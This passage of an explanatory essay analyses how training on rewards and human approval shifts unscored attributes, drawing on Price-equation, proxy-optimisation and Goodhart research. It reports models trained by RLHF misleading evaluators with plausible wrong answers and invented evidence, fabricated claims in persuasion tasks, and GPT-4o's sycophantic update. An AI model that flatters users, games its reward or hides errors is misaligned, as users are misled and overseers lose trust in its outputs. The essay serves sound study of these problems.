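Lande and Arnold also distinguish selection within a generation from the evolutionary response in the next one. Selection acts on an animal's observable traits whatever their origin, but only the heritable part of the resulting difference passes to the offspring. A user's choice among four drafts resembles selection without inheritance. The chosen draft has fewer caveats, but the next four come from the same generator unless the company trains on the choice. Training changes the generator, so it affects every later draft.

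*An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* points out that the usual linear form of the biological equation also relies on a normal distribution of the genotype.

### The Price equation applied to training

A more general result needs no such assumption. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, described selection through the relative growth w of each member of a population, meaning its new share divided by its old share. The average of w is always one, so the change in a trait's average is

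Cov(w, g) + average of (w · Δg),

where Δg is any change in the trait within a member. Price remarked that the equation also covers selection that has nothing to do with genes, and gave the example of a course that students are more or less likely to pass depending on their IQ. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, the second term is zero, and the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who enrolled and those who passed.

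For a generator, the population is the set of possible outputs, and w is an output's new probability divided by its old one. Changing the model does not change the number of caveats in a given text, so the second term is again zero. Substituting w = e^(r/λ)/Z into the equation gives the exact shift between the starting model and the ideal solution, at any pressure.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to put natural selection, Bayesian updating and common methods of training neural networks into one form. Frank also stresses that the equation is only a way of writing down change and assumes nothing about its causes. An experiment therefore cannot refute the equation, but it can show whether researchers can estimate the covariance from samples well enough to account for what training does to a real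 model.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Before and during training, the researchers gave the model 512 test questions with wrong suggestions and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it.

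Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. With suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with none, the effect at the end of training was near zero. Following a suggestion raises the expected reward only if the suggestion is right more often than the model's own answer, which would explain the difference. The sum of the covariances estimated at each update came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. The reward checked only correctness, so no biased rater was involved.

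A second experiment tracked attributes inside the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it trained on arithmetic word problems. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They chose five features that correlated positively with reward at the start, five that correlated negatively and five with a correlation near zero. Over twenty updates, the first group generally rose, the second generally fell, and the third stayed close to its starting level. To keep the second term of the Price equation at zero, they trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which they say may be impractical in a realistic training run.

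### Where the starting correlation stops being a guide

The estimate ρ · σ_g · σ_r/λ rests on three assumptions. The first is that training can change the probability of each output separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so rewarding one kind of answer can change the probability of others that earned no reward, and an attribute can spread beyond what the reward favoured. The Price equation still holds, because w is defined by how each output's probability actually changed, but the formula with e^(r/λ) does not.

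The other two assumptions are that the correlation measured under the starting model persists and that the pressure is mild. They are connected because the correlation can change more under greater pressure. The covariance changes at a rate equal to the average of (g − ḡ) · (r − r̄)², where ḡ is the attribute's current average. This average is zero when the attribute and the reward jointly follow a bell curve, so the starting correlation remains valid. It is not zero if, for example, an attribute is common among fairly good answers and rare among the very best.

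Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind, which the following example applies to caveats with added numbers. Suppose half of the starting model's answers have no caveats, and each earns a reward of 1. Of the other half, which have caveats, 90% are clumsy and earn 0, and 10% are excellent and earn 3. The average reward is 1 without caveats and 0.3 with them, so the covariance rule predicts fewer caveats.

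| Pressure (1/λ) | Share of answers without caveats, by the mild-pressure estimate | Actual share in the ideal solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 55% |
| 1 | 68% | 48% |
| 2 | 85% | 15% |

The share of answers without caveats rises to 55% and then falls, because excellent answers with caveats gain probability fastest. Once these raise the average reward above 1, every answer without caveats is below average and loses probability. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same effect with four possible outcomes. At a pressure of 1, the two best outcomes gain probability, and at a pressure of 10, only the best one does. As the pressure increases without limit, an attribute takes whatever value the highest-scoring output has, which may be extreme.

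Correlations also changed in the feature experiment by Soubki and colleagues. The features they tracked stopped moving after about three to five updates, while the model's accuracy on its training problems kept improving, so the covariance between those features and the changes in probability must have gone from clearly positive or negative to about zero. They therefore describe the equation as a way to account for changes between checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training), not to forecast them. Predicting a whole training run from its first checkpoint would also require an assumption about how the covariance changes.

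## When an omitted attribute is driven to an extreme

Under unlimited optimization pressure, a generator produces the highest-scoring output, where an omitted attribute tends to take an extreme value if it competes with something the reward counts. For example, if the reward counts confident claims and the answer's length is limited, every caveat takes space from a confident claim, so the highest-scoring answer tends to have few or no caveats.

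### A limited resource and an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. A person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources rule out some combinations, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a *proxy*, an objective that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps moving to combinations that score higher on it.

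If this process settles on a final combination, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. The score would rise, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose a team has 100 hours to divide between a program's features and its security. If it spends a hours on features and b hours on security, the result is worth √a + √b, so each extra hour on either adds less than the one before.

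| Hours on features | Hours on security | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

An even split gives the highest value. An objective that counts only features moves all the hours to features, which lowers the value to 10. Moving the first 25 hours lowers the value by about 0.5, and moving the last hour alone lowers it by about twice as much.

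If the team had started with 10 hours on features and 90 on security, the same objective would first have raised the value from 12.6 to 14.1 and then lowered it to 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found this pattern in an example of a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy counts only the first two because the others are harder to measure. Total value rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. It eventually fell below that point whichever two attributes the proxy counted.

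The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made this point earlier, in an online discussion called *The Myth of AI*, where he wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This does not always happen. Keeping a visitor logged in for thirty minutes takes as much programming time as keeping them logged in for thirty days, so competition for programming hours does not push the session length either way.

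### How low the value can go

If the team uses all its hours, its result is worth at least 10, because neither attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the value below any given level.

One condition is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The other is compactness, which requires that, for any given level of value and ignoring the floors, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a result that is either impossible or worth less than that level. Compactness holds, for instance, if the attributes' values add up and so does their resource use, each attribute has diminishing returns that shrink towards zero, and every extra unit uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

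Some attributes, such as a bank balance, can go negative, and the harm from omitting one depends heavily on how far it can fall. Suppose the value is −e^(−a/10) − e^(−b/10), with a + b still equal to 100. An even split is worth about −0.01. An objective that counts only a pushes b to its floor, which gives a value of about −1 if the floor is 0, −148 if it is −50, and −22,000 if it is −100.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem shows only that value would fall if the floor were low enough, not that it will fall. In one of his examples, happiness x and beauty y must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and value is their sum. A machine that starts with 2 of each and maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Neth also points out that the theorem excludes every measure of value with a lowest possible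 level, although proxies can fail badly under those too.

He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute start above its floor and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the starting state. When this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing. The team that starts with an even split meets the condition. It fails for a team that spends 16 hours on features and 9 on security and wastes the other 75, because that team's result is worth 7 and would improve to 10 if all 100 hours went to features.

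For an unseen attribute, it therefore matters how good its value was before training and how much harm its worst value would do. Training cannot worsen an attribute that already has its worst value, as account lockout did in all five applications built from the basic prompt.

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that each gain on the proxy is a real gain. The wasteful team would keep its 9 hours of security and spend the other 91 on features, for a value of 12.5. Another remedy is for a person to keep revising the proxy, so that the machine always shifts resources from the attribute where they currently matter least to the one where they matter most. Neth replies that the person would then have to measure every attribute, and the difficulty of measuring them was the main reason for using a proxy.

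### Objectives that count everything but weigh it wrongly

Neth notes, as a limitation of the model, that a proxy could depend on every attribute but in a simpler way than the person's values do. For example, someone who does not know how much two attributes matter might just add them up. This is closer to how a reward model works, since it takes the whole answer as input. Any attribute in the text can therefore affect the score, though perhaps by the wrong amount.

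The damage depends on the kind of error. If the team's objective is 2√a + √b, it gives features twice their proper weight. The split that maximizes it is 80 hours on features and 20 on security, which has a value of 13.4, only 5% below the maximum. If the objective is instead 1.01a + b, its weights are nearly equal, as they should be, but it has no diminishing returns. An hour on features always scores slightly more than an hour on security, so security gets no hours even though the objective includes it, and the value falls to 10.

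Cross and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call an objective a *tradeoff proxy* if it increases with every attribute people value but may trade those attributes off differently than people do. Their theorem assumes that the possible combinations of attributes are bounded. A combination is *efficient* if no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Unlimited optimisation of some tradeoff proxy brings the value down to a given amount or lower if, and only if, some efficient combination is worth no more than that amount.

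Every way of using all 100 hours is efficient, and the worst is worth 10. A proxy that counts both attributes can therefore do as much damage as one that ignores security, but no more. In the researchers' example, an AI system runs a restaurant with an objective that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such objective rises with both but is highest when the restaurant serves the most meals and satisfaction is zero.

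They also prove two results that do not involve attributes. In one, people and the AI system each rate a finite number of possible states from 0 to 1, and training limits the share of states on which they disagree. If people rate no state as perfect and training permits even one disagreement, a proxy can lead to the worst state. For example, at a railway junction with four possible settings, the system might agree with people about three and give a perfect rating to the one where two trains crash.

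If people rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings, a proxy of this kind has to rate every perfect state lower than people do and a bad state higher. With 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, its ratings would differ from people's on 100 states, so a guarantee that they differ on less than 10% of states rules it out.

The other result assumes a continuous range of states and continuous ratings. Some proxy still leads to the worst state, however small the permitted disagreement. The proof adds a very narrow spike to people's true ratings at the worst state. A test that samples states at random is unlikely to detect the spike.

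These theorems show that harmful proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural. The theorems also concern unlimited optimisation, and the e^(r/λ) formula shows how much optimisation a spike would need. Suppose one harmful output starts with a probability of one in a million and scores 0.1 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. In the ideal solution, its probability is about 7 in a million at λ = 0.05, 2% at λ = 0.01 and 99.8% at λ = 0.005. Real training might never sample such a rare output, and so could not reinforce it directly.

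Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that bad outcomes are typical when the optimiser is capable enough. Their agent knows how its environment works and maximises a fixed objective that scores outcomes, not actions. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe, meaning a result far worse than an agent acting with no knowledge would achieve. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want, and a million comparisons between two answers supply at most a million bits.

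In the same model, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right limits on its capability is useful. The result therefore applies less directly to a text generator trained under a KL penalty than to an agent that controls its surroundings.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, so developers should set a limit on principle. For example, as the team that starts with 10 hours on features moves more hours, its proxy score rises steadily, but the true value starts to fall after 40 hours have moved.

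### Whether a KL penalty is enough

The usual limit in post-training is the KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso investigate whether this penalty works when the reward is partly wrong. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error and ask when increasing the sum also increases quality.

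The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *light-tailed* if its probability falls at least exponentially with its size, as in a bell curve, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. For bell curves this follows from the covariance rule, because the covariance of quality with the reward equals the variance of quality.

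When the error is heavy-tailed, a generator can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence. Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. If the generator raises that to once in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 1 or more. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, because it averages over all outputs and 999 in every thousand are almost unchanged. If the error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require 0.5 nats. If the generator instead makes heavy-tailed errors above a million more frequent, from one in 10¹⁸ to one in a million, it gets the same gain with only about 0.00003 nats.

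True quality hardly moves in this example, since nearly all outputs stay the same. The average of e^(r/λ) is infinite for every λ, so the ideal solution from earlier does not exist. A selector would also see something different from a gradual loss of caveats, because almost every draft would be normal. A selector who looked at eight drafts would see an extreme one less than 1% of the time.

Kwa and his co-authors tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for random strings were harder to classify. The highest-scoring string the researchers found by searching scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing that string 1% of the time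 would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty would easily have prevented it.

This is reassuring about two fairly small models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. A reward of 1 for passing tests and 0 for failing cannot have a heavy tail, since it has an upper limit. Capping other rewards also prevents a heavy tail but can introduce new errors. For example, the researchers say a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

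### When more reward means less quality

A light tail does not guarantee a good result if the error depends on quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and optimised against smaller reward models trained to imitate it. Quality, as measured by the stand-in, first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Kwa et al. think this can happen with light-tailed rewards because the error depends on quality.

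They give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for middling ones, with quality between −1 and 1, it includes an error with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only the answers above some minimum reward then gives these averages:

| Minimum reward | Average quality if the reward were exact | Average quality with the error |
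|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 0.32 |

Although the error averages zero at every level of quality, raising the reward cutoff eventually gives worse answers. Nearly all answers with a reward above 4 are middling ones with a large positive error, because excellent answers are much rarer. At still higher rewards, average quality recovers a little and approaches 1, the top of the middling range. The paper gives the limit as 0, which seems to be a slip, but with either limit, average quality stays low however high the reward goes.

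One possible source of this dependence is the drift Eisenstein and colleagues describe, in which training moves the generator away from the outputs that raters saw.

### Quantilizers limit every output at once

A KL penalty limits the average change in the logarithm of an output's probability, so the probabilities of a few outputs can still change enormously. In the heavy-tailed example, the probability of the extreme outputs rose a million-fold with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats. A quantilizer limits the change in each output's probability, and Jessica Taylor's proof of a bound for it takes only a few steps.

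Let π₀ be a trusted distribution over outputs. Rank the outputs by score, keep the top fraction q of the probability, and sample from what remains. An output in the top fraction now has probability π₀(y)/q, and any other output has probability zero (an output on the boundary falls in between). Therefore no output's new probability exceeds π₀(y)/q. Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. The expected cost is the sum of each output's probability times its cost, so

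expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under π₀.

With q = 0.01, a flaw that affects one output in 1,000 under the trusted distribution affects at most one in 10 under the quantilizer, and it reaches that rate only if every flawed output is in the top 1%. The proof does not depend on what the cost function measures, so the bound covers every unseen attribute, including those nobody has thought of.

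The e^(r/λ) formula has a much looser limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.1, training can make an output up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as one design that limits optimisation.

A quantilizer limits how common a rare disaster can become, but it does not prevent ordinary by-product shifts. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. An attribute with a correlation of −0.2 with the score then falls by 0.53 standard deviations, nearly as much as the 0.6 by which training reduced caveats in the earlier example. The KL divergences are also close, at 4.6 nats for the quantilizer and 4.5 for training.

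### The dispute over generated faces

In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out a single component can ruin the result. For example, an agent that shared all of people's values except their dislike of boredom might create a future that repeats one perfect moment forever. People have used pictures of faces to argue about whether this applies to systems that learn from examples.

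Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that this shows only what happens when a component goes to zero. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose does not look like a face, yet image generators that learned from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Grace argues that a child drawing from memory might forget the nose, just as a person writing down human values might forget boredom, but a system that learns from a lot of data makes smaller errors.

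The example of the team's 100 hours supports only part of this. Doubling the weight on features did little harm, but leaving out diminishing returns did as much harm as leaving out security. A small error in the objective is therefore safe only if the objective keeps roughly the right shape.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that the right test is the image the system scores as most face-like, rather than typical pictures. He is correct when optimization pressure is unlimited, because a scorer can agree with people almost everywhere and still have its peak in the wrong place, as the spiked proxy shows.

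*Catastrophic Goodhart* comes close to running this test for text. The best string its search found was probably close to gibberish, since the chat model gave each fragment a probability of roughly one in 24,000, but the string still scored well above the chat model's average text. The best ordinary answers may have scored higher still, so the search does not show that gibberish scores highest.

Others reply to Soares that generators sample rather than maximise. An image generator trained to match a collection of photographs should produce noseless faces about as often as they appear in the collection, and a base model that predicts text should behave similarly. Post-training is different because it increases a score. In the formula, an extremely large λ gives sampling from the starting model, and a λ close to zero gives Soares's maximiser. Assistants lie in between, and their position matters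 because the one-in-a-million output stays rare at λ = 0.05 but dominates at λ = 0.005.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein also replied to Grace in 2022, defending the broader case for AI risk. The comparison with faces is also weak because a photograph of a face directly shows what the generator should produce, whereas a rater's comparison records only which answer someone preferred. A system could learn those preferences perfectly and still get wrong whatever the raters missed.

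Grace also expects economic pressure to limit maximisation, because customers will not want systems whose side effects outweigh their benefits. She concedes that some side effects will fall on other people, so the market may still favour more maximisation than is good for society. Customers also cannot avoid a side effect they do not notice.

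## What training for approval does to attributes raters do not check

Raters who compare answers for AI companies cannot react to a flaw they do not notice. A rater with a minute to compare two answers about a medicine can tell which one reads better but may never look up the dose. Training on these ratings can therefore change the dose the model gives, or leave a wrong dose uncorrected, before any user sees an answer.

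### How a blind spot enters the reward

In the standard method for training a reward model, the log-odds of a rater choosing answer A over answer B (the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's) equal the difference between the two rewards. Xing replaces this with

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after studying both answers carefully, and β is the attention the rater pays to that difference, which can be as low as zero. η is the rater's default leaning, which includes anything that sways the choice without study, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. The formula is adapted from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people acquire less information when its cost is high, and β is one divided by that cost.

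Suppose answer A gives the right dose and answer B gives one ten times too high, a difference worth Δ = 4. Raters who study both answers (β = 1) choose A 98% of the time. If few raters check doses and β is only 0.05, the log-odds are 0.2 and they choose A 55% of the time. The reward model then scores A only 0.2 higher, the same margin it would give an answer that was slightly better in a way everyone noticed.

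Suppose B also uses a familiar format, which raters favor by 0.5 in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing A become 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so raters choose A only 43% of the time and the reward model ranks B, the dangerous answer, higher. If the KL penalty has strength λ = 0.1, the e^(r/λ) formula multiplies the odds of B against A by e^(0.3/0.1) = e³, or about 20.

Xing shows that a reward model can make such a mistake and still fit the raters' choices perfectly, so engineers can't rely on a poor fit to reveal it. If raters pay equal attention to every pair, and each answer's format has its own fixed appeal, a reward equal to β times the true value plus that appeal reproduces the raters' choices exactly. The reward model then counts the format's appeal as part of the answer's value.

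Collecting more comparisons is of limited help. Suppose raters have no default leaning and one answer is better by 1. By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 comparisons when β = 1 and at least 325 when β = 0.1. When η and β are unknown, no number of comparisons is enough, because a 55% split could come from a large difference that raters barely noticed, a small one that they noticed fully, or a slight leaning between two equally good answers.

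Using more raters removes only the errors that raters do not share, just as averaging reward models removes only the errors that the models do not share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this to raters' working conditions. If long exposure to distressing material makes raters in general favour, say, warmer answers, averaging does not remove the shift, and it enters the reward. They propose a way to audit models for this effect but have no data yet on whether it occurs.

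### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Attention can also differ from pair to pair, which causes a stranger error. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and raters have no default leaning. With one choice of scale, the comparisons look like this:

| Comparison | True difference | Attention (β) | Raters who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
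| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

This could happen if B and C have nearly the same wording, so that C's mistake stands out, while A takes a different approach that is hard to compare with either. Most raters choose the better answer in every pair. But if engineers collect equal numbers of each comparison and fit the standard model, it gives rewards of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

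This happens because rewards lie on a single scale, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The raters' log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to 2.4, but their log-odds for A over C are only 0.4. The fitted model spreads this mismatch over all three pairs, which gives B a higher reward than A. At λ = 0.1, training would then make B about 3.4 times as probable as A if the two started out equally probable.

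Xing looked for the same kind of mismatch in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs among 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no single scale can represent made up 4.2% of their total variation. In simulations where voters followed a single scale, chance produced 2.5% on average, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

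This is statistical evidence against a single scale, but the misfit is small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many voters and prompts, so differences in taste could produce the same pattern even if every voter was attentive. The test also cannot detect the errors that matter most for unseen attributes, such as a liking for a format that all raters share, because a shared liking fits on a single scale.

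Decision times may provide some information that votes don't. Xing analysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about how large the difference between the bars was. Decision time gave some, averaging 2.2 seconds for equal bars and 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. Comparing bars is much simpler than comparing medical answers, but annotation platforms already tend to record decision times.

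### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could write and run their own tests.

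The researchers trained the question-answering model separately against two reward models, one built from human judgments of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed its two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

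| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard.

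The best evidence about the cause comes from a further run in which the researchers trained the models on true correctness. These models did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The effect therefore comes from the gap between the reward and correctness, not from reinforcement learning alone. The models had only seven billion parameters, which was modest even in 2024, and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems or to evaluators with more time.

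Training also changed attributes that no one had scored. The trained model's programs contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear structure made the error easy to locate.

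### Confidence as a by-product

After training, the people judging the question-answering model also became surer of their mistakes, more often marking a wrong answer as correct with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. These figures are rough because the payment scheme discouraged people from reporting that they were unsure.

A confident tone probably contributed. Readers notice tone at once but need attention to check whether a claim is true, so tone can act like the default leaning η. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive, but their own experiment did not vary tone separately. The trained model's arguments also contained fewer self-contradictions and more plausible invented evidence, including made-up statistics, and either change could have persuaded people.

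If approval does favour confidence, users lose a useful signal. Suppose that before training, a model gives half of its answers confidently, with 80% of them right, and hedges on the other half, with 50% right. Overall, 65% of its answers are right. If training makes every answer confident without changing its content, only 65% of confident answers will be right. A user who still expects 80% will trust the model too much, although its accuracy has not fallen.

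### Training for buyers, voters and readers

Companies can also train a model directly on what an audience chooses. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models were told to stay truthful while writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose between two versions of each message.

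In one form of training, a model learned to imitate the version that the majority had picked. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages against their sources. The results for training with comments were:

| Model and task | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
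|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The simulated buyers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so they could not check whether the pitches were true. In one pitch, the trained model invented the claim that a watch case was silicone, although the description did not mention the material. A specific claim like this can make a pitch more attractive.

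The paper's abstract reports relative increases, which sound larger than the changes in the table. For example, the 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

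Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. This fits the covariance rule, since truthfulness can correlate positively with the reward for one model or audience and negatively for another. The simulated audience was a reasonable stand-in for people in the one case that El and Zou checked, where human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

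### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with ChatGPT in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

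In a first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

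Under the covariance rule, adding a mild reward could reverse a trend, because an attribute's covariance with a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of its covariances with each one. Suppose flattery has a covariance of −0.1 with the main reward and +0.3 with thumbs-up ratings, and the two weights add up to one. Training then reduces flattery if the thumbs-up reward has less than a quarter of the weight and increases it if the thumbs-up reward has more. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.

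OpenAI's update passed the tests that usually decide a release. It did well on standard evaluations, and in a small trial, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. It decided to trust the users' ratings over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

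The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured user approval, which was part of what the company had just trained the model to increase. A model that gains approval by flattering people will do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

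OpenAI called its explanation of this episode an early assessment. Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so the recovery does not show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

### Sycophancy in 2026

The problem persists, but current models differ widely. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models from eight developers on 349 factual claims. For each claim they generated prompts from users who seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no view, and excluded prompts that offered new evidence. Other language models estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference to the reply, and a score of 20 means the reply's log-odds shift about a fifth as much as the user's.

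In August 2026, the leading models' scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A model with a score of 28 that would express 50% confidence to a neutral user would express about 65% to a user who is 90% sure.

Models deferred much more when users gave them a task that assumed a doubtful claim. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, and the leading models ranged from 17 to 70. At 70, the same user would get a reply that expresses about 82% confidence. A person who asks for a report based on a mistaken premise is therefore less likely to hear about the mistake than one who asks whether the premise is true. The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one language model than on those written by another.

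Other tests are also sensitive to their set-up. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which asking "are you sure?" made models change their answers in 46% of classification tasks. It also cites work in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of a statement changed the result substantially.

Users may still prefer the less accurate assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4 mini with no added instructions and with three different sets of instructions. One set told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two asked for milder or stronger sycophancy. They first measured how often each version stayed accurate when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the version with no added instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

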